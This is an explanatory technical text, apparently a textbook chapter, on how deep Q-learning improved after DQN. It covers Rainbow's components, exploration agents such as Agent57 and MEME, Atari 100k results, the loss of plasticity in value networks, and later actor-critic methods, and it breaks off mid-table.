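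## Which later changes raised the scores, and what did the hardest games need?

After DQN, researchers fixed its weaknesses one at a time. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six of these fixes in one agent, whose median score was nearly three times DQN's. The agent still scored close to zero in a few games, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Those games needed agents that explored better and took account of more distant rewards. The first agent to beat the human tester on every game needed about 41 years of play.

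### Five repairs besides Double DQN

One of Rainbow's six components is Double DQN, which reduces overestimation. The other five address different faults.

DQN draws stored transitions uniformly, so it trains as often on transitions it already predicts well as on those it gets badly wrong. Prioritised replay makes the chance of drawing a transition proportional to |TD error|^ω, using the error from the last time the network trained on it. Rainbow sets ω to 0.5, so a transition with 16 times the error is drawn four times as often. New transitions enter the memory with the highest priority, so they are usually drawn much sooner than under uniform sampling. A weakness is that a transition with a random outcome keeps a large error even after the network has learned the average, so the program may keep drawing it when there is little left to learn.

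The action values in a state are often nearly equal, but DQN has to learn each one separately. The dueling network splits after the convolutional layers into two streams. One outputs a single value V(s) for the state, and the other outputs an advantage A(s,a) for each action:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − mean of A(s,·)

If V is 15 and the advantages are 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.1 and the action values are 15.2, 15.0, 14.9 and 14.9. Without subtracting the mean, the network could add 5 to V and take 5 off every advantage without changing the action values. Training on any one action also corrects V, and so moves the estimates for all the others. The mean-expansion layer that Nagarajan and colleagues proposed in 2026 also shares value across actions, but needs no extra stream.

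A one-step target passes a reward back by only one action per update. Rainbow uses three real rewards before it bootstraps:

y = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ · maxₐ′ Q(s₃,a′)

If only the third action earns a point and the highest value estimate after it is 2.5, the target for the first action is 0.98 + 0.97 × 2.5, or about 3.41. Hessel and colleagues tried targets with one, three and five rewards. Three and five both did well early in training, and three did best by the end.

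An ordinary Q-network estimates only the average return, so it assigns the same value to an action that always returns 5 and one that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Distributional learning instead estimates the probability of each possible return. The best-known version, C51, fixes 51 possible returns, spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10, and outputs a probability for each return and action, which is 918 outputs for 18 actions. The agent still picks the action with the highest average return.

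To build a C51 target, the program takes the predicted distribution for the best next action, multiplies every possible return by γ and adds the reward. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1, a return of 2.0 becomes 0.99 × 2.0 + 1 = 2.98. This is not one of the 51 values, so the program gives 55% of its probability to 2.8 and 45% to 3.2. The loss measures how far the predicted distribution for the action taken is from this target distribution. Each transition trains the network on 51 probabilities instead of one number.

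The fifth repair replaces ε-greedy exploration, which acts at random equally often in every situation, with a noisy network. Each weight in this network's fully connected layers is the sum of a learned number and a random one, whose typical size the network also learns. The noise makes the estimates vary from step to step, so the agent's choices vary too, even though it always takes the action with the highest estimate. Training can shrink the noise at different rates in different parts of the game, so exploration can fade where the agent has learned enough and continue elsewhere.

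### What Rainbow gained

Hessel and colleagues compared Rainbow with DQN and with agents that had only one or two of the repairs. The table gives median human-normalised scores over 57 games, for the idle starts and human starts described earlier.

| Agent | Idle starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| Double DQN | 117% | 110% |
| DQN with noisy networks | 118% | 102% |
| Double DQN with prioritised replay | 140% | 128% |
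| Double DQN with a dueling network | 151% | 117% |
| DQN with C51 | 164% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

Rainbow trained for 200 million emulator frames per game, which took about ten days on one graphics processor. It matched DQN's final median score after 7 million frames, which took less than ten hours, and passed the best of the other agents after 44 million.

Several of the scores Rainbow was compared with come from earlier papers, and all of them come from each agent's best version, which can hide collapses in performance later in training. Rainbow also used a newer optimiser, Adam, so some of its lead over the published DQN may not come from its six changes to DQN.

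Hessel and colleagues removed the agent's components one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step targets lowered performance the most, and the full agent beat both reduced versions on 53 of the 57 games. Van Hasselt and colleagues later found that prioritised sampling makes soft divergence more common and that targets with more real rewards make it rarer. Multi-step targets may therefore make prioritised replay safer to use.

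Removing C51 made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames. After that, the agent without C51 fell behind, mostly on games where it was already near or above human level. Removing noisy networks lowered the median score and badly hurt performance on several games, but slightly improved it on others.

Removing the dueling network or Double DQN from Rainbow hardly changed its median score. For Double DQN, the likely reason is C51's fixed range of returns. Rainbow's actual returns were often above 10, the highest return its distribution could represent, so it tended to underestimate them. This cap already counteracts overestimation, which leaves Double DQN less to correct. Hessel and colleagues suggest that Double DQN might matter more with a wider range.

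How much a component helps depends on what else the agent contains. C51 gave the best score of any single addition to DQN, but removing it from Rainbow lowered the score less than removing prioritised replay did. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends treating Rainbow as an exercise in matching repairs to faults and warns against adding mechanisms at random. It also cites Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021), who argued that smaller benchmarks can reveal different interactions between the components.

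### Why some games stayed near zero

In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer has to climb ladders, jump over gaps and avoid enemies before earning the first points. From human starts, DQN scored 47 points, DQN with noisy networks scored 55, and Rainbow scored 154.

Until a reward arrives, every target is the network's own estimate for the next state, multiplied by γ. These targets don't favor one action over another, so the agent depends on chance to find the first reward. With 18 actions, uniformly random play produces a particular sequence of ten actions about once in 3.6 trillion attempts, and the 2015 agent made 50 million decisions in training. The odds of finding a reward are better than this because many sequences could reach one, but Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) note in *Agent57* that the hardest exploration games may need hundreds of actions before the first positive reward.

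The ε-greedy rule makes the problem worse after the first million decisions (4 million emulator frames), when ε has fallen to 0.1. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate nine times out of ten, and without rewards the ranking of the estimates is arbitrary. It takes any particular other action about 0.6% of the time.

Finding a reward is not enough if it comes long after the actions that earned it. With γ at 0.99, the agent's effective horizon is about 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 decisions, or under seven seconds of play. A reward 1,000 decisions away, a little over a minute of play, is multiplied by about 0.00004.

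In Skiing, the player races downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. The only reward comes at the end and depends on the total time, so an agent that misses an early gate is penalized much later, in a single reward that also reflects every other mistake. Raising γ to 0.9999 gives a reward 1,000 decisions away about 90% of its weight. Badia and colleagues tested this setting with R2D2, a descendant of DQN whose recurrent network carries a memory from step to step. R2D2 then beat the human tester on Skiing, but across the full set of games it became very unstable and scored worse.

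### Rewarding novelty

One way to handle missing rewards is to add a bonus to the game's reward when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state. If the agent stored states in a table, it could count its visits to each one and shrink the bonus as the count rose. But when the states are screens of pixels, almost every count would stay at zero.

In 2016 Marc Bellemare and other DeepMind researchers replaced these counts with pseudo-counts. They used a model that estimates how probable a screen is, given the screens the agent has already seen. Let ρ be the model's probability for a screen and ρ′ its probability after training on that screen once more. The pseudo-count is

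N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If a screen made up 5 of the 99 seen so far, a model that simply counted would give ρ = 5/99 and ρ′ = 6/100, and the formula would return 5. A model that generalises gives a count above zero even to a new screen, if it resembles earlier ones. The bonus is roughly proportional to 1/√N, so a hundredfold rise in the count cuts it to about a tenth.

Random network distillation, from 2018, gives an exploration bonus without estimating probabilities. It trains one network to predict the output of another, whose random weights never change. The prediction error can serve as the bonus because it is high on unfamiliar screens and falls on screens the agent keeps seeing.

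An agent that follows novelty bonuses may use up the bonuses along a path and then lose the way back to where it should have continued. Go-Explore, by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, instead keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one, and explores from there. In its best-known form it returns by restoring a saved state of the emulator, which requires no play. According to Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Go-Explore also passed the human benchmark throughout the Atari set. They point out that it recognises similar situations by shrinking the screen in a way that is highly specific to Atari. Restoring a saved state also requires a simulator, so this form of the method would not work on a robot.

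### Agent57

Badia and colleagues built on an earlier agent of theirs, Never Give Up (NGU), which combines two kinds of novelty. One number, e, measures how new a screen is compared with those earlier in the same game. It falls quickly during a game and starts afresh in the next. Another, α, comes from random network distillation and fades slowly over the whole of training. The bonus is

bonus = e · min( max(α, 1), 5 )

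When e is 0.3, the bonus is 0.3 for a screen familiar from earlier games (α of 1 or less), 0.9 if α is 3, and at most 1.5. Because e resets with each game, the agent still has a reason to cross well-known rooms to reach new ones.

NGU uses one network to learn 32 policies, each with its own discount factor and its own weight β on the bonus. The exploratory policies have a large β and a short horizon, since bonuses are frequent, and the others have a small β and a long horizon. NGU beat the human tester on 51 of 57 games, but it failed on some that other agents play well. In Surround, where R2D2 achieves the best possible score, NGU played no better than a random policy.

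Badia and colleagues traced part of the trouble to learning game rewards and novelty bonuses in one network. They reproduced it in a 15 × 15 room with a coin that earns 1 point and ends the game when picked up. The best policy for points walks straight to the coin, while the best policy for novelty visits every other square and avoids the coin. As the weight on novelty grew, NGU's policy for earning points got worse. Agent57 uses separate networks for the two kinds of reward and adds their estimates. Its policy for earning points stayed good over a wide range of weights, and the score on Surround rose to nearly the best possible.

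Agent57 also stops giving all 32 policies equal playing time. At the start of each game, a controller picks a policy, usually favouring those with the highest scores over the last 160 games. On Skiing it soon settled on a long horizon. On Gravitar and Beam Rider it started with exploratory, short-horizon policies and later moved to longer horizons. The discount factors go up to 0.9999, so the controller can use a long horizon on Skiing without having to use one on the other games. Finally, Agent57 trains its recurrent network on stretches of 160 steps instead of 80, which helped most on Solaris, another game with delayed rewards.

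Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. It passed the benchmark on 51 of them within 5 billion emulator frames. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye took longer, and Skiing took 78 billion frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about 41 years of play, or 390 times as much as the 2015 agent had. The Skiing benchmark was hard to beat partly because the human tester's score was about 92% of the way from a random score to the best possible one.

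### The same games with less play

Kapturowski and colleagues then built MEME, an agent that beat the human tester on all 57 games within 390 million frames per game, or about 75 days of play. On average, it needed 63 times fewer frames than Agent57 to beat the tester on a game, ranging from 9 times fewer on Road Runner to 721 times fewer on Skiing.

MEME's most important change from Agent57 was in how it computes targets. Agent57 took its next-state values from a target network, which delays the spread of new information. MEME takes them from the current network. To guard against instability, it skips a transition when the current estimate is already far from the target network's estimate and the update would push it further away. In tests on eight games, undoing both changes hurt performance more than any other single removal. MEME also trains all its policies on every transition, whichever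 policy produced it, and reuses its data more than Agent57 did.

The table shows the scores agents reached with different amounts of experience, as compiled by Kapturowski and colleagues. MuZero and Muesli learn a model of the game as well as values, and MuZero also uses its model to plan ahead. The 5th percentile gives an idea of how an agent does on its worst games.

| Agent | Emulator frames per game | Games above the tester | Median | 5th percentile |
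|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 200 million | 49 | 1,006% | 28% |
| Muesli | 200 million | 52 | 1,077% | 15% |
| MEME | 200 million | 54 | 848% | 100% |
| MEME | 1 billion | 57 | 1,185% | 119% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 51 | 2,041% | 0% |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 57 | 1,933% | 116% |

MuZero has the highest median score, but its 5th percentile was lower after a hundred times more play. The extra experience raised its scores mainly on games it could already play. Agent57 and MEME have lower medians, but they learned something in every game. MEME's tuning favoured this, since the eight games used to choose its settings included Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Skiing. MEME still trained a separate network for each game, and the hard exploration games were among the last it mastered.

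### A better network for the same algorithm

Some later gains needed neither new exploration methods nor vast amounts of play. In *Hadamax Encoding*, Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet (2025) changed the convolutional part of PQN, the parallel Q-learning method without replay memory or a target network, and kept all its other settings.

DQN's filters shrink the image by moving several pixels at a time. The new encoder moves them one pixel at a time and then keeps only the strongest response in each small patch, a step called max-pooling. Each layer also applies two sets of filters in parallel and multiplies their outputs position by position. A product is large only where both responses are large, so one layer can detect that two patterns occur in the same place. The third change replaces the rectifier with a smoother function that lets small negative values through.

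After 200 million frames on 57 games, with five runs per game, the median score was 80% higher than ordinary PQN's. The agent passed Rainbow's published 200-million-frame score after about 90 million frames. A full run took under four hours on an A100 graphics processor, compared with under two for PQN. In shorter tests, removing max-pooling lowered the score the most. The same encoder raised C51's score by about 70% across ten games, so the benefit is not specific to PQN.

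This agent still explores with the ε-greedy rule, and it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. On Skiing it scored −29,971, far worse than random play, which scored −17,098. A better network does not help the agent find rewards that its exploration never reaches. Kooi and colleagues suggest adding new exploration techniques as a next step.

### Learning from 100,000 decisions

The Atari 100k benchmark limits an agent to 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 emulator frames, on each of its 26 games, which is 1/500 of Rainbow's usual budget. Early progress came simply from retuning. *CURL* (2020) describes the data-efficient Rainbow of van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) as Rainbow with settings chosen for this budget.

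Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF), a value-based agent from 2023, uses a larger network, trains on each transition many more times, and periodically resets some of its weights so the network can keep learning.

World-model agents instead learn to predict how the game will respond and train largely on simulated play, which lets them learn more from a small amount of real experience. The table compares both kinds of agent with the 2026 ensemble of Q-networks by Chen and colleagues, who compiled the scores.

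| Agent | Type | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-efficient Rainbow | Value-based | 35% | 19% | 18% | 2 |
| DreamerV3 | World model | 112% | 47% | 49% | 9 |
| STORM | World model | 127% | 58% | 64% | 10 |
| DIAMOND | World model | 146% | 37% | 64% | 11 |
| BBF | Value-based | 225% | 92% | 105% | 12 |
| Ensemble of Q-networks | Value-based | 180% | 105% | 107% | 14 |

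The two strongest agents in the comparison on this benchmark, BBF and the ensemble, are both descendants of DQN. BBF has the higher mean, but about 70% of its lead comes from Breakout and Demon Attack. The ensemble has the higher median and beats human level on two more games than BBF.

The ensemble learns from little play by doing more computation. It trains 16 networks with four updates per decision, so each network uses each transition about 128 times on average, compared with eight for the 2015 agent. Chen and colleagues ran it on one RTX 5090 graphics card. The best update rate varied by game. Four updates per decision worked better than one or two on Alien and Amidar, but the score on Breakout peaked at a lower rate and then fell. On Bank Heist, the score was still rising at eight updates per decision.

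World models may help mainly because an agent learns useful features by predicting the game. If so, an agent could get that benefit without imagined play. Fujimoto and colleagues built their value-based agent, MR.Q, on this idea. They proved that, with fixed features and linear estimates, learning values directly gives the same solution as computing them from a learned model of rewards and transitions. The error in that solution is at most the model's worst error multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Features that predict rewards and next states well should therefore be good for estimating values. The proof does not apply to MR.Q, which learns its features and estimates values with a nonlinear network. MR.Q trained much faster than general-purpose world-model agents and had fewer weights.

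Kapturowski and colleagues object that a budget this small pushes researchers towards games where exploration is easy, and may prevent any real learning on the others. The results on Private Eye, a hard exploration game among the 26, support this. The human score is 69,571 points, while the ensemble scored 100 and BBF about 41. STORM, the best world-model agent in the table, reached 7,781, which is 11% of the way from random play to the human score.

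## Why do value networks lose the ability to learn?

The ensemble of Q-networks on Atari 100k got worse at Breakout when it trained too often on the same experience. This happens to many value-based agents, and a common explanation is that their networks lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data or new targets. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) defines a network as having lost plasticity when further training improves it less than it would improve a freshly initialised network.

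Bootstrapped learning can reduce plasticity because the targets and the data keep changing. The 2015 agent updated its target network about 1,250 times. Each update created a new fitting problem, which the agent started from the weights it had learned for the previous one. Starting from earlier weights can reduce accuracy even in supervised learning. In 2020 Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams found that a network trained on half of a dataset and then on all of it was less accurate than one trained on all of it from scratch.

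Plasticity can be measured directly. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, shift each of a network's outputs by a random amount between −1 and 1 and train a copy of the network to match the shifted values for a fixed number of steps. Plasticity is the share of the error that this training removes:

plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

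Their random shifts give a squared error of about 0.5 at the start. If training brings it down to 0.1, the plasticity is 0.8.

### Features that shrink to a few dimensions

In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured how many of the 512 dimensions of its last hidden layer a trained Q-network uses. They put the layer's outputs, or features, for many states in a matrix, with one row per state, and computed its singular values, which give the strength of each independent direction in which the rows vary. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that account for at least 99% of the total strength. For example, if the singular values are 90, 9.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the effective rank is 2, because the first two add up to 99.5 out of 100.

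When DQN learned from fixed recordings of Atari play, the effective rank dropped after an initial period of learning and often ended between 20 and 100. Scores generally fell as the rank did. Four times as much data did not prevent the drop. In agents that collected their own data, more updates per step made the rank fall sooner.

Further tests narrowed down the cause. On a small grid world, the rank collapsed even when each round of fitting started from new random weights. It also collapsed when the network only evaluated a fixed policy. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the bootstrapped targets with the actual returns, the rank no longer collapsed.

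One explanation is that gradient descent learns the strong patterns in its targets much faster than the weak ones. With fixed labels this does little harm, since the weak patterns stay in the labels and further training can pick them up. With bootstrapping, the network produces its own next targets, so they also lack any pattern it has lost, except for what the rewards and the game's transitions restore. Suppose each round reproduces 99.9% of a strong pattern and 90% of a weak one. After 50 rounds with nothing to replace the losses, 95% of the strong pattern is left and 0.5% of the weak one. The proofs behind this explanation cover simplified networks that evaluate a fixed policy.

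If low rank caused the poor scores, raising the rank should improve them. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, the square of the largest singular value minus the square of the smallest, which pushes the singular values closer together. With the penalty, DQN trained on a small fixed dataset improved on all 16 Atari games tested, by a median of 74.5%. When agents collected their own data, Rainbow's median score rose by 20.6% but DQN's fell by 11.5%. The researchers concluded that the penalty treats a symptom of the problem.

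### Fitting one target after another

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of changing targets without using a game. They took 1,000 images of handwritten digits, generated a target for each from a network with random weights, and trained a second network on those targets for a fixed number of steps. Then they drew a new random network to supply new targets, kept the trained weights, and repeated this 30 times. The error at the end of each round grew over the rounds, most in small networks, but it fell in networks with about a million weights, or a thousand per image.

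They then took saved copies of DQN, Rainbow and a related agent from different points in training and trained each for 50,000 steps to fit random targets on screens from its own replay memory. Copies from later in training did modestly worse on most games, so ordinary Atari agents do lose some of their ability to learn.

The damage was greater in games where rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, where nearly every target is close to zero, some agents' features shrank towards zero for every screen. Among the games on which Rainbow scored below human level, agents whose features had low rank reached less than half the human score. Those with high rank tended to do better, though high rank did not guarantee a good score. One run on a version of Pong with fewer rewards made no progress until its features recovered.

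InFeR, a remedy for this problem, adds ten extra outputs to the network and trains them to match their values from before training began, multiplied by 100. This keeps the features from drifting too far from their starting point. InFeR improved Rainbow's overall results on 57 games, mostly through gains on games where Rainbow was far below human level. It slowed learning on others, such as Asteroids, though a wider last hidden layer reduced that harm. On Montezuma's Revenge, Double DQN scored nothing without InFeR, but with it overtook ordinary Rainbow late in training while still exploring with the ε-greedy rule. Poor exploration is therefore only part of the reason such games are hard, since an agent can also find a reward by chance and fail to learn from it.

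### The weight of early experience

While a replay memory is still filling up, an agent trains on old transitions more often than on recent ones. Suppose the agent makes 100,000 decisions, trains on 32 stored transitions after each, and discards nothing. It will use the transition from decision 1,000 about 147 times and the one from decision 50,000 about 22 times.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that agents overfit to early experience and then cannot learn from later experience. They worked mainly with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for robot control in which one network chooses actions and others estimate action values. In their most extreme test, SAC collected 100 transitions with a simulated four-legged robot, trained on them 100,000 times, and then continued as normal. After almost a million new transitions, it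 had still not recovered.

A second test shows that an agent can collect the data it needs and still fail to learn from them. SAC with nine updates per step learned poorly, but when Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay memory to a new agent with random weights, the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance.

They therefore proposed periodic resets, which give part or all of the network new random weights but keep the replay memory. On Atari 100k they reset only the last layer of SPR, a descendant of Rainbow, every 20,000 steps, because the earlier layers hold features that take a long time to relearn. The interquartile mean rose from 38% to 47.8% over 20 runs per game. On the robot tasks they reset all of SAC's networks every 200,000 steps, and its score rose from 501 to 656.

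Resets helped most at high replay ratios. They raised SPR's score by over 40% at four updates per step and more than doubled SAC's at 32. Resets also helped more when the targets were noisier. They raised SPR's score by up to 40% when targets were built from 20 real rewards, but gave no gain when targets were built from three.

### Units that stop responding

If a hidden unit's weighted sum is negative for every screen, its rectifier always outputs zero. The unit then contributes nothing, and its gradient is zero as well, so training cannot bring it back directly. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, scored each unit by its activity relative to its layer:

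score = average size of the unit's output / average size over all units in the layer

They call a unit dormant if its score is at or below a threshold. If a layer's units average 0.5 and one unit averages 0.02, that unit's score is 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, so it is dormant at the threshold of 0.1 used in most of their experiments.

The share of dormant units in DQN rose steadily during training. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier, first with fixed labels and then with labels they reshuffled periodically. Dormant units became rarer with fixed labels and jumped at each reshuffle. DQN also developed dormant units when it learned from a fixed set of recorded experience, but not when the targets were fixed too. They concluded that moving targets contribute much more to dormancy than changing data does.

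Units that went dormant mostly stayed dormant, and removing them during training did not lower the agent's score. But losing them hurt later learning. When Sokar and colleagues trained a DQN agent with many dormant units to imitate a better agent's network, the DQN agent got worse as training went on, while a network that started with random weights kept improving.

ReDo checks for dormant units at intervals and recycles them. It gives a unit's incoming weights new random values, so that the unit responds to screens again, and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the network's output hardly changes. On 17 Atari games, DQN's performance collapsed at higher replay ratios, meaning more updates per step of play, but with ReDo it benefited from the extra updates. Recycling randomly chosen units or the most active ones instead made performance collapse.

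In newer networks, the size of a unit's output is a poor guide to whether the unit can still learn. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give three reasons in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*. Normalisation rescales a whole layer, so a unit's output no longer reflects that unit alone. Networks with parallel branches add the branches together before the output is measured. With activation functions other than the rectifier, an output near zero can still be useful.

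ReDo's score can be computed from the size of a unit's gradient instead of its output, so that it measures how much the unit is still learning. In a plain rectifier network, every unit with zero output also has zero gradient, and the two versions worked equally well on an image-classification test. In a large network with branches and normalisation, which controlled simulated dogs and humanoids, ReDo missed many units that had stopped learning and reset others that were still learning. Recycling by gradient gave higher task scores in that network, though most tasks had only four runs and the method was not tested on Atari.

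### Overfitting, or values out of control?

A high replay ratio makes all of these symptoms worse. The rank falls sooner, more units go dormant, and resets help more. The natural explanation is that the network overfits a small amount of data. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that the value estimates diverge and the network then spends a long time unlearning them.

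They repeated the extreme test of Nikishin and colleagues on a simpler task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. The agent collected 1,000 random transitions and trained on them 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 times. The more it trained, the higher its value estimates rose and the longer it took to start learning afterwards, though it could still learn. The estimates were far too high even for the transitions in the training data, which an overfitted network would have estimated accurately.

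Like Achiam and colleagues, Hussing and colleagues trace the divergence to overestimated values for actions missing from the data. SAC's target uses the value of the action its policy would choose next, which the agent may never have tried. Adam, the optimiser, then worsens the problem by carrying the direction of earlier updates into later ones. When Hussing and colleagues kept the policy close to the recorded actions during this phase, the divergence was much smaller but did not disappear.

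Their remedy divides the features by their length before the last layer. For example, features of 3 and 4 have a length of 5, so they become 0.6 and 0.8. The features then have a length of 1 for any input, and the last layer has to learn how large the values should be. With this one-line change, the estimates stayed reasonable in size and the agent started learning immediately. On a set of 15 simulated control tasks, it did about as well with 8 updates per step as an agent with resets did with 32.

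In ordinary training at 32 updates per step, the estimates also diverged at arbitrary times, which is hard to explain by early experience alone. But this evidence comes from SAC, and Hussing and colleagues did not test DQN. DQN has a similar weakness because it takes a maximum over all actions, including ones the agent has not tried in that state.

Bordne and Biedenkapp found signs of both problems when they added random noise to SAC's observations on three simulated robot tasks. On the four-legged robot, strong noise made the value estimates diverge, and training did not recover. On a humanoid, the estimates did not diverge, but many agents still failed, some with only mild loss of plasticity. On the easiest task, noise kept the networks more plastic, but the more plastic agents scored slightly lower, so plasticity does not always limit the score.

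### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What the program does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | Gives some or all layers new random weights | Scores drop after each reset, and the agent needs a large replay memory to recover |
| Recycling units | Replaces the weights of inactive units | Someone has to choose the threshold |
| Shrink and perturb | Scales all weights down and adds a little noise | Disturbs useful weights along with the rest |
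| Normalisation | Limits the size of the features | Can leave a slow loss of plasticity in place |
| Weight decay or dropout | Penalises large weights or switches off random units | The right strength differs between tasks, and weight decay can hold down values that ought to grow |
| Smaller learning rate | Changes the weights less per update | Many units still go dormant |

Sokar and colleagues compared several of these on DQN at one update per step. Weight decay did about as well as resets, and ReDo did better than both. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter helped, but less than ReDo. Doubling or quadrupling the network's width helped only slightly. In tests by Nikishin and colleagues, resetting the optimiser's running averages along with the network made almost no difference, because those averages soon adjust.

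The drop in performance after a reset matters most where a bad decision has serious consequences, as on a real robot. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid it with two networks. One acts while the other learns from the same replay memory. At fixed intervals the program resets the acting network and swaps the two networks' roles, so a freshly reset network always trains before it acts.

The AltNet experiments measured average return over the whole of training on four simulated robot tasks. With one update per step, ordinary resets lowered the score on a running cheetah from plain SAC's 614 to 527, while AltNet reached 656. With four updates per step on the four-legged robot, plain SAC scored 241, ordinary resets 686 and AltNet 702. AltNet's returns fell when the memory was cut from a million transitions to 400,000, and also when the resets were stopped once learning seemed to have levelled off.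 AltNet also requires training a second network.

Another approach changes which transitions the network trains on. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, point out that new experience has less influence as the memory grows. After k games, the newest game supplies 1/k of the gradient, or 10% after ten games and 0.1% after a thousand. They prove this for the last step of a game, where the target contains no estimate. At earlier steps the moving targets also contribute to the gradient, and a memory of fixed size stops growing once it is full, so the effect on DQN is probably smaller than these figures.

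Their method, sample weight decay, makes recent transitions more likely to be drawn:

weight = max( minimum weight, 1 − age / T )

If T is a million steps and the minimum weight is 0.1, a transition 250,000 steps old has a weight of 0.75, and everything older than 900,000 steps has a weight of 0.1. The method raised Double DQN's scores on Breakout, Demon Attack and Phoenix, with five runs each. It also improved SAC's scores on a humanoid running task by 17% to 30%, with the largest gain at five updates per step, the highest rate tested. Favouring older transitions instead lowered the scores and the size of the gradients.

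Plasticity may not fully explain these gains. In tests by Fedus and colleagues, training on more recent experience also raised most scores, except in games where rewards are rare, and none of Wu and colleagues' three Atari games has rare rewards.

Rankings of the remedies are hard to trust, because nearly every paper that proposes a method reports that its own works best. Bordne and Biedenkapp, who were not proposing a method, found that resets alone did better under noisy observations than layer normalisation alone or the two combined. When the noise affected actions instead, adding normalisation to resets helped slightly.

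### Is there one cause?

Researchers do not agree on why value networks lose the ability to learn. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a shift from explanations based on early overfitting to ones based on measurable properties, such as inactive units, growing weights and falling rank. But Maheshwari and colleagues state that the precise cause is still unknown. They cite 2023 work by Clare Lyle and others that constructed counterexamples to every proposed measure, in which the measure's link with plasticity vanished or reversed.

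The experiments consistently show that the damage can occur without changing data. Rank collapsed, units went dormant and values diverged even when agents trained on fixed data. In all these cases, the targets came from the network's own estimates. Explanations based on early experience or the shrinking influence of new data fit these results poorly, although either factor could add to the harm.

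The success of resets seems to contradict the work on rank, since Kumar and colleagues found that new random weights did not stop rank from collapsing. The targets may explain the difference. In Kumar and colleagues' grid world, each new network still trained towards the estimates of its collapsed predecessor. When Nikishin and colleagues reset SAC, they also reset the target networks, which removed the old estimates. A full reset therefore removes inactive units, large weights and inflated values together, so its success cannot show which of them had been limiting the agent.

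## What did DQN lead to, and does deep Q-learning scale?

Researchers were building on DQN long before anyone studied why its networks stop learning. On 26 January 2014, 38 days after the first DQN paper appeared, Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind, though the dates alone do not show that the Atari results prompted the purchase. Over the following years, DeepMind and other groups kept using neural networks to estimate returns, but many dropped the replay memory, the maximum over actions, or both.

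### Parallel play instead of a memory

In 2016 a DeepMind team led by Volodymyr Mnih, the first author of both DQN papers, introduced A3C, which replaces the replay memory with agents that play parallel copies of a game and update one shared set of weights. A3C beat the best earlier Atari agents in half the training time, on an ordinary multi-core processor instead of a graphics card.

A3C is an actor-critic method, which means that it learns a policy (the actor) as well as values (the critic). The actor gives each action a probability, written π(a|s), and the critic estimates the value V(s) of the state. The agent draws an action at random from the actor's probabilities, observes the return R, and updates the actor's weights:

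θ ← θ + α · ( R − V(s) ) · ∇ log π(a|s)

The policy-gradient update makes an action more likely if the return is higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely otherwise. It doesn't need a maximum over actions, because the agent only has to sample an action, not compare all of them. But the data must come from the current policy or one close to it, so the agent cannot keep training on a million old transitions.

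PQN, the parallel method without a replay memory, later showed that Q-learning can also use this kind of parallel play.

### Actions that nobody can list

DQN outputs one value for each of up to 18 joystick moves and picks the move with the highest value. A robot arm with seven joints has a continuous range of motor commands for each joint. Even ten settings per joint would give ten million combinations. Connecting DQN's 512 hidden units to that many outputs would take more than 5 billion weights, compared with about 1.69 million in the entire 2015 network when there are four actions.

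DDPG, which DeepMind researchers published in 2015, trains a second network to do the maximising. The actor takes the state and outputs a single action. The critic takes the state and an action and outputs a value. DQN's designers had rejected this layout for the critic because it needs a separate pass for every action, but with an actor there is only one action to evaluate. Training shifts the actor's weights in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate for its action, and the target becomes

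y = r + γ · Q(s′, μ(s′))

where μ(s′) is the actor's choice in the next state. DDPG kept DQN's replay memory and target network, although its target network moves a small part of the way towards the current one after every update instead of copying it at intervals.

Many of the experiments on lost plasticity use soft actor-critic (SAC), whose actor outputs a probability distribution over actions, which keeps the agent exploring. Actor-critic methods of this kind inherit DQN's overestimation, because the actor is trained to favor actions with high estimated values, including those whose estimates are too high. The usual remedy is to train two critics and build the target from the lower estimate.

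QT-Opt, a 2018 Google system for robot grasping, searches for the action with the highest Q-value instead of training an actor to choose it. It evaluates 64 random movements with the Q-network, keeps the best six, draws 64 more that resemble them, and takes the best of those. After training on 580,000 grasps by seven real robot arms, it succeeded on 96% of its attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects. This is strong evidence that Q-learning can work outside a simulator, though a grasp involves only a short series of decisions.

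| Method | Replay memory | Target network | How it avoids listing every action |
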